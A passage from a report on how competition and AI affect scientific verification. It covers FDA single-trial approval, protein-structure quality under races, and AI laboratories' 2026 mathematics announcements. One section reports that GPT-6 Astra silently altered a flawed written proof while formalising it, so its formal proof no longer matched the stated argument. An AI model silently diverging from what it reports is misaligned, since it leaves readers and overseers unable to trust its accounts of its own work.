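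The hardest errors still seem to need a person who suspects them. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that no model it tested found a true error in an economic theory paper without substantial human guidance. Every model at first endorsed a flawed proof from 1985, whose correction had appeared only that month. With guidance, one model later built a counterexample. The paper still concludes that a competent economist working with such a model can already do better than current refereeing. Adding models helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

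Shared weaknesses also limit how much AI can strengthen deterrence. If a laboratory and its rivals can use the same checker, the laboratory will run it before publishing and fix what it finds. This improves the literature, but the rivals' checker is likely to miss the errors that remain. A checker that reads only the paper also can't show whether the experiment would work a second time. Begley and Ellis found that papers they could not confirm often presented a single experiment that didn't reflect the whole data set. The missing results are omissions, the kind of error that every system in Litvak's test failed to catch.

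### Where the conditions hold

Competition rewards checking when errors surface soon, people can trace them to their authors, and they harm those authors more than getting ahead of rivals helped them. Preclinical cancer research, the laboratory work that comes before trials in patients, meets none of these conditions. It can take many years to learn whether a finding helps patients, because the usual measure of success is survival. Companies that discover a problem earlier may not say which paper was wrong. By the time an error comes to light, the authors may have spent years gaining citations, grants and promotions from the paper.

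Mathematics comes much closer, at least for famous problems. Specialists start looking for mistakes as soon as someone claims a solution, everyone knows who made the claim, and the claimant loses the credit if the proof is wrong. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern. Liu reports that it supplied formal proofs for all ten results it announced in August 2026, while about half of the 722 manuscripts it released in October were unverified. Mistakes in the ten were probably more likely to be exposed, though formalising ten results is also much easier than formalising 722.

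The penalty needed to deter a laboratory also depends on the error rate. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten small results from their current research as a test for AI, and an OpenAI model proved about five of them correctly. If half of all unchecked proofs are wrong, the penalty needed in the two-laboratory race falls from 267 to 80, so losing the prize of 100 is a sufficient deterrent. If the error rate is below 40%, losing the prize is not enough.

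## The case that many checks are too slow already

A third group expects competition to remove some checks and thinks it should. Checks delay true findings as well as false ones, and the delay can do more harm than the errors would have. The people who run a check may never notice this harm, so they have little reason to speed up until a faster rival forces them to.

### Two errors a gatekeeper can make

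Anyone who decides whether a finding may go ahead can accept something false or hold back something true. More checking makes false acceptance rarer, but it holds back true findings for longer. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it works, and another trial would take a year. Suppose also that 10% of such drugs are harmful, and that the trial would catch all of them. If a harmful drug would kill N people before anyone noticed, the trial saves lives overall only if

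0.1 × N > 0.9 × 1,000,

which means N must exceed 9,000. If half of such drugs were harmful, 1,000 would be enough, and if only 1% were, N would have to exceed 99,000. More reliable AI would therefore weaken the public case for a slow check as well as the laboratory's private motive to do it.

The harm from false acceptance is usually easier to see than the harm from delay. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market because its maker had not tested it adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), about 20,000 Americans still received it as an experimental drug, and ten deformed babies were born as a result. Doctors could trace those injuries to the drug. A patient who dies while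 a good drug is still in trials looks like any other who died of the disease, and the family has no reason to blame the regulator. Even conscientious officials may therefore be too cautious.

Competition can expose this kind of harm. When patients in one country can buy a drug that another country is still testing, people can see what harm the delay does. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States had introduced far fewer. Seidman points out that whether that was bad depends on how valuable the missing drugs were.

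The argument from visibility works better for dangerous drugs than for useless ones, because accepting a useless drug can be as hard to notice as delaying a good one. A useless drug causes no striking injuries, though it may keep a patient from taking something that works. Seidman adds that doctors learn little about a drug from their own experience unless they run large controlled experiments.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

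In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress tightened the drug law. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The new law also required them to show that the drug was effective, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over how companies tested drugs on people. The paperwork was already growing before the change, and it kept growing afterward. Seidman reports that one company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

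Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined whether the 1962 law had benefited consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a model to data from 1948–62, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law.

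Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug would fall as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug was introduced with demand four years later and found little difference. By his estimates, as Seidman summarises them, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

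The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to changes in demand and predicts a recovery that never came. Both steps are open to doubt. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, the law would account for a shortfall of about 11 drugs a year rather than 25. The comparison with Britain supports Peltzman, because a worldwide slowdown should have affected both countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

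Peltzman's estimate of the savings is weaker. If doctors can't tell from experience that a drug doesn't work, as Seidman suggests, demand for it won't fall even when it is ineffective. Peltzman did check his result against expert evaluations of drugs and reached the same conclusion. His article also leaves out safety, which he covered in a longer study. In that study he had to guess how many disasters like thalidomide the law prevented and how long it delayed major advances, which Seidman calls highly speculative.

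Critics of the FDA have since built on Peltzman's work. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) concludes that the agency "kills and harms, on net". It compares the United States before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with the many unapproved uses for which doctors prescribe them. The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drug prescribed this way has already passed the FDA's safety tests for another use. *Peltzman Revisited* applies his approach to more recent changes and finds very large net benefits from the faster approval of vaccines in 2020. But a pandemic is an extreme case, because each month of delay does unusually great harm.

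### One pivotal trial instead of two

The 1962 law requires evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". For decades the FDA took this to mean at least two pivotal trials, the main trials on which a company bases its application. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works or results from similar drugs. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

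They accept that a second trial protects against luck. A drug with no effect has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance of passing two. But they argue that this protection mattered more when companies tested drugs without understanding them. Companies now study how a drug acts in the body, and can see whether it changes the intended biological measures, before they pay for a large trial.

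The value of the second trial therefore depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter, each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, and a company drops a drug if it fails any required trial.

| Share of drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 450 | 50 | 12.5 |
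| 50% | 2 | 405 | 95 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 | 90 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 81 | 19 | 0.6 |

If half the drugs work, the second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs but loses 45 good ones. If only a tenth work, it keeps out about 22 and loses nine. These figures leave out confirmatory evidence, which would screen out some useless drugs under the one-trial rule, and the time patients wait for drugs that pass both trials. Prasad and Makary don't say what share of drugs they expect to work, though their argument depends on it.

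Prasad and Makary also point to cost and quality. A pivotal trial can cost $30–150 million and take years. Two trials don't help much if both compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong outcome, and they say reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. They cite imatinib, a leukaemia treatment, as a drug whose benefit was plain. The FDA approved it in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and the effect later showed up in national death rates. But blood counts are a surrogate, a stand-in for what matters to patients, and they list reliance on surrogates among the reasons the FDA might still ask for a second trial.

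The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reports that Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the decision. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had relied on a single study, mostly for cancers and other serious or rare diseases. She expected the new default to matter mainly for common ones. Drugs for common diseases may go to many more people, so a mistaken approval could affect more people.

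Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug maker Viatris, warned that the FDA could mistake outlier results for breakthroughs, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Luck helps some drugs pass their first trial, so successful trials tend to exaggerate the benefit. A second trial corrects that exaggeration even when the drug works. Puranam would accept one trial if it were larger and more rigorous, or if the FDA enforced further studies after approval.

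*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports other reservations about the decision. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked whether Prasad and Makary had consulted anyone and whether other countries would now lower their standards too. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but thought a short article could not cover the details. An industry expert questioned how much companies would save, partly because they also sell in countries that may still want two trials.

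The one-trial default outlasted Makary, who resigned and was replaced by Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner in May 2026. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* shows that Diamantas did not keep all of Makary's policies, but in June the FDA put the one-trial default into draft guidance. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company that runs one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence. For severe, rare or poorly treated diseases, the FDA may accept more uncertainty after weighing it against the risk of rejecting or delaying an effective treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking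 for a second trial.

The draft leaves the law unchanged, and the FDA invited comments until 22 September before starting work on a final version. The agency's leadership has since changed again. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that Brenner is replacing Diamantas, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post in November.

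### Results before understanding in mathematics

In mathematics, the dispute is partly about whether people should understand a result before they build on it. In his reply to the Fields medallists, published in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen argues that once software has checked a machine-made proof, mathematicians can build on it before anyone fully understands it. Interpreting such a proof may take many people, but he thinks this work could help them decide what is worth understanding. He also counts it as a discovery if a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine.

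Nguyen's argument justifies announcing a result before anyone can explain it, but only if someone has checked it. He relies on formal verification to establish that a result is true, so his argument doesn't cover roughly half of OpenAI's October manuscripts, which were unverified. He also assumes that someone will explain a solution after someone else has received the credit for it. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response on the same site, agrees with the medallists that mathematics is about understanding. But he notes that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers, and thinks mathematicians should change those rewards instead of just blaming the machines.

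In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the medallists' claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. That describes some mathematicians, but others mainly want to solve problems, and seek understanding because it helps. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that they have the wrong temperament. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

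He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and he is not arguing for faster announcements. He also agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the patterns he found helped him understand later lessons. Mathematicians who love solving problems may lose at least as much as the others if machines solve them first.

### A wasteful check and a faster rival

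People often conflate the claim that a check is wasteful with the claim that a rival's speed is a reason to drop it. Prasad and Makary argue only that the second trial is often unnecessary, and they mention no rival country. Four months later, the US health department made the same policy part of Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to "restore American leadership in clinical trials". *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) discusses the programme as an attempt to catch up with China.

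One way to separate the claims is to ask whether the check would be worth dropping if there were no rivals. If it does more harm than good, a regulator should drop it even if every other country keeps it. If the only reason to drop it is that a rival might drop it and move faster, the regulator has no reason to act before the rival does. Once a rival has dropped it, doing the same may protect a company's sales or a country's industry, but the check is still just as useful to patients.

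A faster rival can strengthen the public case for waiting. In the earlier example, a year-long trial of a working drug led to 1,000 deaths by delaying the drug. If a rival brings an equally good drug to the same patients after six months, the delay leads to only 500 deaths, and the number of people a harmful drug would have to kill to justify the trial falls from 9,000 to 4,500. But the company running the trial may lose most of its market to the rival, so competition pushes it hardest to skip the trial when patients lose least by waiting.

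A rival's experience can still show that a check is wasteful. If a country drops a second trial and its new drugs are just as safe and effective, the second trial was probably catching few problems. But finding this out takes years and requires someone to keep testing the drugs after approval.

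## Whether competition has lowered the quality of science

If competition weakens verification, scientists should be least careful with the findings that most people are racing for, whereas if it rewards checking, they should be most careful with those findings because more rivals will look for mistakes. These predictions are hard to test in most fields because nobody can objectively score how well scientists carried out a study. Structural biology is an exception because its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with standard scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data.

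Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these structures, each the first released for its protein or a close relative. They found that the structures of the most important proteins had the lowest quality.

### Weighing quality against pre-emption

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists pursue the same project without seeing each other's progress. Each first invests in getting started, which for a protein mostly means growing a crystal of it. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work on the result before publishing. More time improves the quality, with diminishing returns, but gives the rival longer to publish first.

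Let Q(m) be the quality she reaches after m months, g the probability that the rival has also got started, and d the share of the first prize that she loses by coming second. The rival may have started up to Δ months before or after her, with every date equally likely. If she works longer, her quality rises at the rate Q′(m), but her chance of winning falls by g/(2Δ) a month. When both scientists choose the same m, and neither minds waiting for the reward, they stop when

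Q′(m)/Q(m) = gd / (Δ(2 − gd)).

Scientists stop sooner if a rival is more likely, if the penalty for coming second is larger, or if rivals tend to start closer together. The project's importance doesn't appear in the formula, because it raises the reward for quality and the reward for winning in the same proportion. Its effect is indirect. Scientists invest more in starting important projects, which makes a rival more likely, so both scientists spend less time on the work.

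### What the protein data show

Hill and Stein measured a protein's importance, which they call its potential, by predicting how many citations its structure would receive in three years. They based the prediction only on what scientists could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted two teams as racing if the second had already uploaded its structure when the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure. They measured quality by combining three scores that the archive calculates or checks, so authors can't inflate them.

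Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and their structures were finished sooner and had lower quality. The table gives the results of three further comparisons.

| Comparison | Time spent | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High potential against low | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern among scientists less concerned with priority | Over 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
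| Human proteins against others | About 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Survey: rival likely against rival unlikely | 6 months less | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations moves a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

Any extra difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain little of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, the gap shrank by only a tenth. Careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it either, because the same scientist tended to produce lower-quality structures for her more important proteins.

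The second comparison in the table uses structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. For unimportant proteins, the two groups' structures were similar in quality. Quality fell in both groups as importance rose, but it fell further among the scientists who compete for publications. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may compete a little too.

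The subtraction works only if hidden difficulty rises with importance by the same amount in both groups, which is uncertain because the genomics groups chose simpler and less studied proteins. The comparison with human proteins avoids this problem. Researchers compete more over human proteins because of their medical uses, yet these proteins are, if anything, slightly less complex than others. This comparison instead assumes that competition is the only reason human structures are worse. The measure of time is also imperfect because it includes writing the paper but leaves out growing the crystal, which can take the longest.

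Only the survey assigned competition at random. Hill and Stein told some structural biologists that a rival was probably working on a similar project, and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. Planned checks differed much less, perhaps because scientists don't like to admit they would skip them. About a tenth of the people Hill and Stein contacted completed the survey, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. Each of these comparisons could mislead for a different reason, but all point the same way, so competition is the most plausible explanation for much of the gap.

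The result fits poorly with the view that competition rewards checking. Specialists can see how precise a structure is, but scientists still rushed the important ones, so the benefit of visibly better work evidently did not outweigh the advantage of being first.

Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 responses. Ten of the eleven estimates showed that scientists planned fewer checks when they expected a rival, and nine of them were statistically significant. In most other fields, though, scientists' expectation of a rival rose less with a project's importance, so competition may do less harm to the most important work there.

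These findings compare projects with one another, so they don't show that science as a whole has got worse over time. A low-quality structure also isn't necessarily wrong. It may be good enough to show what a protein does but too imprecise for designing a drug. About 35% of the structures from scientists outside the genomics groups fell short of a proposed resolution standard for drug design. Competition may make scientists work harder or attract better ones, and Hill and Stein don't claim to know how much competition is best.

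### What it costs to repair hurried work

Other scientists later improved many of the hurried structures. Replacing each original with the best later version recovers about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition. This supports the idea that science corrects itself, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, far longer than the few months the original team had saved. A better structure also usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the work.

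To estimate the cost, Hill and Stein multiplied the number of repeat structures by the cost of solving one:

- Counting only repeats that fully met their test for improved quality, there were 18,963. At $80,000 each, they cost $1.5 billion.
- Counting every repeat, there were 54,816. At $160,000 each, they cost $8.8 billion.

These totals cover the period since the archive opened in 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The upper figure includes many repeats that did not improve quality, and competition is probably not to blame for all of them. Even at the higher price, the repeats that brought some improvement cost about $3.3 billion. Some scientists might have improved these structures even without a race, while others may have saved money by building on the first version. However, the figures exclude the losses from waiting for a usable structure, such as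 delays to new drugs. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

### How much the losers lose

The pressure to hurry depends on how much worse it is to come second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 1,611 races in the same archive. In each race, the losing team had already uploaded its structure when the winner's became public. The losers had nearly finished, so comparing them with the winners largely isolates the reward for being first.

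The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the pair's total. It was only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Most of the loss of citations came from appearing in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was only 4%, so editors have considerable control over the size of the loss.

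Structural biologists expect to lose much more. In a survey of 822 of them, the average respondent thought the loser would receive 59% fewer citations. They also estimated a 27% chance that a rival would pre-empt them between submission and publication, whereas Hill and Stein found it was about 3%.

In the earlier two-laboratory race, with prizes of 100 and 20, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile was about 267. If second place is worth 79, as the citations suggest, the required penalty falls to 70, but if laboratories believe it is worth only 41, the required penalty is about 197. Telling scientists how much second place is actually worth could therefore make them hurry less, even if journals changed nothing.

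Their fear isn't entirely mistaken, however, because losing a race affects a scientist's later papers as well as the losing one. Scientists who lost received 20% fewer citations to their future papers, and novices who lost received 34% fewer.

### Making second place worth more

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) studied the same pressure in a simulation where scientists choose how much data to collect. A larger sample gives a more reliable answer but takes longer to collect. When the simulation rewarded publishing first, the population evolved towards smaller samples, which made its findings less reliable. This is a simulated result, but it shows how rushing could spread through imitation, as careless methods did in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

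The effect was weaker when teams received more reward after a rival had pre-empted them (scoop protection). It was also weaker when each study was harder to start, which discourages running many small studies instead of a few large ones. A university article about the research, *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021), adds that making large amounts of data easier to collect would reduce the temptation to use small samples. AI could therefore have opposite effects, since it may make data easier to collect but also makes studies easier to start.

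Some journals already offer scoop protection. In 2017, eLife announced that it would not penalise a manuscript because a similar paper had appeared a few weeks or months earlier, and PLOS journals have a similar policy. The citation results suggest that scoop protection could remove much of the loser's disadvantage if leading journals adopted it too. But Tiokhin told Biocompare, in *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science*, that the policy is "no panacea". It reduces the reward for finishing first but doesn't directly reward better work.

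Another approach is to end the race earlier. Crystallographers once had an informal rule that if a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams would leave it to solve the structure. In Hill and Stein's model this is a sensible place to stop, because having several teams makes it more likely that one gets started, but once one has, a second adds nothing. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, suggests that governments could subsidise collaborative research, which gives scientists less reason to cut corners.

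### When the checkers have to hurry

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied time pressure on reviewers rather than researchers in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, although the estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare.

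The FDA disputed the data and the conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected errors in their data but maintained that approvals just before a deadline carried more risk. Because of those corrections, the original figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Harder applications may also take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline even if nobody hurried. The study is weaker evidence than the protein data, and its reviewers were under pressure from a deadline, not a rival. It still raises the possibility that checkers with too little time miss more.

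### If AI shortens the research but not the checking

Hill and Stein did not study AI, but their model suggests what might happen if AI sped up only the work that comes before checking. In this application of the model, getting started means having a result in hand, and m is the time spent checking it. More teams would have a result to check, so a rival would be more likely. Rivals would also get their results closer together. If two teams begin on the same day and need 12 and 24 months, they get their results a year apart, but only six months apart if AI halves both times.

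Suppose checking halves a result's remaining shortfall in quality every four months. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of a rival from 50% to 90% and cuts Δ, the largest possible gap between rivals, from 12 months to 6. The formula then gives these choices for two values of d, one close to the loss structural biologists expect and the other close to the measured loss of citations.

| | Second place costs 60% | Second place costs 20% |
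|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 months of checking, 92% quality | 21 months, 98% quality |
| Rival more likely | 11 months, 85% quality | 18 months, 95% quality |
| Rival more likely and closer | 8 months, 74% quality | 14 months, 91% quality |

These figures are an inference from the model, not measurements or forecasts. In the model, faster research can lower quality even if AI makes no additional mistakes. When the penalty for finishing second is 60%, the shortfall in quality more than triples, from 8% to 26%. When the penalty is only 20%, quality is still 91% after both changes, almost as high as it was before AI in the first column. Scoop protection would therefore become more valuable as research speeds up.

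Quality in this example depends on how long checking takes relative to the gap between rivals. If AI also made checking twice as fast, quality in the bottom left cell would return to 85%, because only the greater chance of having a rival would still lower it. So AI could greatly speed up science without this harm, as long as checking kept pace and the number of rivals did not grow.

The calculation may be too pessimistic in treating an unchecked result as worthless. A good AI system may get most results right the first time, and hurrying would then lower quality by less. The calculation may also be too optimistic in keeping the value of second place fixed. If anyone can reproduce a finding in a few hours with the same AI system, a second team may get less credit for it than it would today.

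### How to test it with AI-assisted work

Protein structures are an inexpensive place to start. Hill and Stein's data end in 2018, before AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made accurate predictions of protein shapes widely available. Researchers could repeat the analysis on newer experimental structures to see whether the gap in quality between important and unimportant proteins has grown. But AlphaFold also helps scientists build and check structures, and it may have changed which proteins they consider worth solving, so a wider gap would suggest but not prove that AI had increased the pressure.

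An experiment could separate these effects. A funder could give some teams, chosen at random, AI tools that speed up research but not checking. It could also promise half the teams in each group full credit even if a rival finished first. Every team would record when it first had a result and when it announced that result, and independent experts would look for errors without knowing which group the result came from.

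If AI simply produces worse results, errors should rise by about the same amount with or without the promise. If it makes teams hurry, those without the promise should cut their checking time more, and their errors should rise more. The experiment would need about 900 results in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 15% to 20%, and more to show that the promise changed the size of the rise. Mathematics may be the most practical field for the experiment, because researchers could use formal proofs for much of the independent checking.

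## How AI laboratories released mathematical results in 2026

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced on X that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had only found papers containing solutions he had missed, which OpenAI could have learned by asking him before the announcement. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

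OpenAI checked its most prominent results much more thoroughly in 2026. But it came to rely on formal proofs and made less use of outside experts.

### Software instead of reviewers

At first, OpenAI stressed expert review. In February, it published its attempts at ten research problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without experts. In May, it released a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, Bloom was among the mathematicians from several institutions who reviewed the proof, and a companion paper had nine authors.

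An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model found the ten August results and wrote their formal proofs, and staff prepared the manuscripts with its help. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. None of the ten had been peer reviewed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The formal proofs couldn't show whether OpenAI had given other mathematicians proper credit. The company announced that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University then recognised a key argument in one proof, about packing spheres in high dimensions, from a paper he had co-written in 2016, and he accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Another proof, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research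 misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI reworded its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier work, and he blamed the company's publicity. Specialists found these problems with credit within days, so a few of them could probably have found them before publication.

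### The Navier–Stokes announcement

For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can speed up without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's own account of the work. On 1 September, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The rumours, and the strength of a new internal model, prompted it to try the model on every one still open. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents, copies of the model that could exchange messages and run code, first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 finished a proof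 on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. They had found that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without limit.

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours, about a sixth of the total time, to write and verify the formal proof. A rival that skipped this step would have saved less than a day. Waiting months for journal review would have given rivals much more time.

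The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge was working with Buckmaster in his own time, and neither man's employer was involved. OpenAI believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so after finishing its formal proof it contacted them and offered a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. They had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity under an outside force.

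Both sides announced their results on 8 September. Buckmaster apologised for the state of his papers and wrote that outside pressure had made him publish before they were ready, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. He said OpenAI had taken up the problem only after hearing about his work, and this broadly matches the company's account. He also said OpenAI had twice asked him to remove Alpöge as a co-author of a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

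A further dispute concerns the drafts that Buckmaster and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and says he got no answer. AFP's article in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, reports that he accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach. But Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as writing, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", and reports him saying that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

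OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and says the proofs differ significantly. The company says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's training records to settle the matter.

OpenAI first described its result on a press call, before anyone outside the company could read the proof. By then, as The Next Web pointed out, Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted papers with formal proofs that anyone could run. OpenAI soon posted its own paper and formal proof. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University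 said the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting.

### What the formal proof covers

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper with its formal proof and found that the two use different arguments in places. They point out that an AI system can keep revising a formal proof until proof-checking software accepts it. The software checks that the final version proves the theorem, but not that it still follows the written proof.

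They demonstrated this with a simple theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Astra silently switched to the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid formal proof. The theorem is true and its formal proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

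They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One step solves an auxiliary equation with a source term F, and needs a limit on the size of the solution, N⁻¹F. If ‖·‖ₖ is the largest size that a function or any of its derivatives up to order k reaches, the two versions are:

- in the paper, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in the formal proof, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The formal proof needs one more derivative of F, so it establishes a weaker claim than the paper makes. In another step, which limits the effect of pressure, the paper and the formal proof use different methods and reach different bounds.

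Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the formal proof solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem, but anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate has to check it separately. Timothy Nguyen argues that people can build on a machine's proof before they understand it, which holds for the theorem but not for every step in the accompanying paper.

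Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument covers all possible texts, but people can still compare a particular paper with its formal proof. The researchers did this themselves and found it slow and delicate. But when they told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it located each mismatch in little more than three minutes. OpenAI could have used its own model to look for such mismatches before publishing.

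### The October manuscripts

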